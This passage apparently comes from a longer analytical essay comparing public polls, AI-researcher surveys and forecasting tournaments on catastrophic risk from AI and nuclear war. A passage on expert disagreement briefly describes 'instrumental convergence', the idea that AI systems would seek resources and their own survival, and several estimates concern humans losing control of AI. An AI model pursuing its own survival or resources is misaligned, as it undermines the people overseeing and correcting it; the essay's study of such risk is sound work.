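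In the same poll, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and respondents worried more about AI than about meat production or air travel. That ranking doesn't match today's emissions, because livestock causes more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and data centres cause far less. But respondents may have been thinking of how fast AI is growing, or of a data centre near their home.

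Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, while 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53%. Some of the opposition therefore depends on rivals not developing the weapons, and governments tend to reason about arms in the same way.

CBS News (2026) found some scepticism in March about letting the military use AI to analyse intelligence. People who would not want AI to drive their taxi or handle their finances were more likely to object, so the answers may reflect a general distrust of machines rather than a view about deterrence. That distrust can persist even when there is good evidence that AI performs well. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month (2026), most people wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if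 AI had proved more accurate.

None of this shows whether people think AI makes nuclear war more likely. YouGov (2025) found that 52% of Americans thought the chance of nuclear war had risen over ten years and 9% thought it had fallen, but they may have had reasons other than AI.

### How wording changes the answers

In the most quoted recent poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) reports a sample of 1,202 people and a margin of error of about three percentage points.

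Other polls reported lower numbers. The same month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure ten points lower. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. These results can all be accurate, because a person who thinks extinction is unlikely, with a chance of say 5%, may still be very concerned.

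YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that only 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Yet nuclear weapons worried 66% of Americans in YouGov's 2023 ranking of possible causes of extinction. Anyone who fears nuclear weapons or AI should also fear "a technology", since both are technologies. The vaguer phrase probably did not bring a missile or a robot to mind.

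In that 2023 ranking, AI came fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. When YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% climate change (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Both polls predate the AI incidents of 2026, so the order may have changed.

Answers also vary with politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

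Poll results on AI change a lot when people can choose a middle option. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Gallup (2026) asked about society in general and also let people answer that AI would do equal amounts of each. More than half chose that answer, 39% said more harm, and at most 9% can have said more good. This suggests that most of the people who said more good in the Quinnipiac poll would have chosen a middle option if they had been offered one.

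Americans are more consistent about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with a differently worded question. Between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In an earlier poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, a share within the same range.

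### People who fear AI and expect it to help

People can fear AI and still think it could prevent a catastrophe. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 49% thought both. Believing that companies are trying to make advances is different from expecting them to succeed, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes optimism about scientific advances alongside widespread worry that AI models will harm people.

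Americans seem to have more doubt about whether people would use AGI well than about what it could do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Americans are also growing more pessimistic about whether countries will do enough about climate change, according to a March survey of 3,524 adults by Pew Research Center (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that only a quarter thought the world was equipped to deal with it. Pew's findings are about governments rather than AI, so someone who gave up on governments could still hope, as Hassabis does, that technology will succeed where they failed.

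Fear of AI still had little political influence in June. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name it.

### What specialists expect

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, in which 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

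Estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, though AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys.

The researchers' answers are also inconsistent across questions, which makes both their risk estimates and their dates weak evidence. When Grace's team asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116.

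Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a danger on a par with nuclear weapons. Critics say this focus on speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already does. That objection is about priorities and does not show that the survey's numbers are wrong. The low response rate is a more serious problem, since only about 15% of the researchers Grace's team invited took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Her team paid participants and said little about the topic in the invitation, to avoid attracting only worried researchers. This probably reduced the bias, but machine learning experts still have no special knowledge of how civilisations end.

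Like the public, many researchers are both hopeful and afraid. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more.

In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. He found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own survival. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas, perhaps because learning about them makes people worry, or because worried people read more. Even if AI is a tool people can control, who controls it matters as much for nuclear war as alignment does.

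A more recent survey found that over half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also above 10% for environmental harm.

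Those numbers are less alarming than they look, because a financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can do that much damage. Without the precautions, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Either the risks overlap heavily or the experts set some of the probabilities too high. The experts also rated only the harm AI might do, not the disasters it might prevent.

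Surveys of nuclear and climate specialists rarely mention AGI. In 2024 the Guardian asked scientists with senior roles in writing the UN's climate reports how much warming they expected, and 380 replied. Nearly 80% expected at least 2.5°C this century, and almost three-quarters blamed a lack of political will. This strongly supports Johnstone's argument, although climate scientists are not specialists in politics and most were probably not thinking about AGI.

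Security specialists are more hopeful about one narrow use of AI, cyber defence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 88% of 42 cybersecurity experts expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence. Those gains would help protect nuclear command systems if attackers did not gain as much.

### How likely forecasters think catastrophe is

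In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential and catastrophic risk. The 169 participants were a mixture of superforecasters and experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The specialists in each row are experts on that danger.

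| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.4% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the specialists thought an AI catastrophe more likely. Both groups thought AI more than five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. By either group's estimates, an AGI that ended the nuclear danger but carried the AI risk in the table would therefore offer little to someone concerned only with extinction. Whether it would raise or lower the risk of hundreds of millions of deaths depends on which group is right.

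However, the nuclear figures already include whatever effect the forecasters expected AI to have on nuclear war, so they can't serve as a baseline for a world without AGI. Subtracting one row from another therefore doesn't show how much AGI would reduce the risk.

In 2024 the institute published a separate study of nuclear risk with 110 nuclear specialists and a group of superforecasters. The median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread over the period, these estimates are about 0.24% a year for the specialist and 0.05% for the superforecaster. In Binder's model, that difference moves the best launch date by about 16 years if AGI would remove all of this risk.

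The superforecasters' two nuclear estimates are hard to reconcile. The tournament's 4% chance by 2100 is also about 0.05% a year, but it is for an event that kills some 800 million people rather than 10 million. The superforecasters in the two studies were not all the same people, but a war eighty times as deadly should still be a good deal less likely. Small probabilities like these are rough, even from people with excellent records.

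In another of the institute's studies, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments, but this did not bring the groups together. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They disagreed more about how fast the world can change than about the next few years.

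### Whose forecasts to trust

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

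Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 with guidance from an Anthropic employee.

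Forecasters did better in a comparison covering a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that median forecasts were close to the results on most tests. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a hacking test, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. Underestimating this skill is risky because hacking could threaten nuclear command systems.

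All these scores measure what AI can do. Forecasters who expected slow progress have been better at predicting AI's effects than its capabilities. Todd notes that most people, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. So people can badly misjudge the technology and still be right about its effects, at least for a while.

The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar when it checked its 2022 tournament in 2025. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. But forecasters had been too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper renewable hydrogen and much more carbon removal than companies achieved. Hassabis's hope depends on fast progress in AI producing fast progress in such technology, which did not happen in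 those three years.

The institute also found almost no connection between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how much long-term risk they saw. The superforecasters' record on AI is therefore a reason to distrust the dates they predict for AI progress, but not a reason to prefer the pessimists' estimates of catastrophe.

Company leaders have the best record of predicting AI progress, but this makes their promises about climate and peace only slightly more believable. They can see unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy, which helps them predict the next model. They have no comparable knowledge of what Russian or Chinese leaders will do with their warheads. They also predict dangers. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and anyone who trusts him about the benefits because of his record should take that estimate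 as seriously.

### The forecast that would answer the question

Readers of these forecasts need to know the chance of nuclear war if AGI arrives by some date and the chance if it does not. No published forecast seems to give both. The institute's nuclear study estimated how much different policies would lower the risk, and a secure crisis communications network for nuclear states ranked near the top. It did not estimate how AGI would change the risk.

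*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts of this kind first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Such forecasts are hard to check and easy to misread.

Suppose AGI has no effect on the risk of nuclear war, and the world is equally likely to be tense or calm over the next decade. In a tense world governments race to build AGI, so it arrives 80% of the time, and nuclear war happens 10% of the time. In a calm world AGI arrives 20% of the time and war happens 2% of the time. A forecaster would correctly put the chance of war at 8.4% if AGI arrives and 3.6% if it does not, because AGI's arrival is a sign of a tense world. A reader would wrongly conclude from these forecasts that AGI more than doubles the danger.

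A better question would tie AGI's arrival to something unrelated to politics. For example, forecasters could estimate the risk of nuclear war with and without an unexpected technical obstacle that delays AGI by twenty years. The difference between the two estimates would be much closer to the effect of AGI itself.
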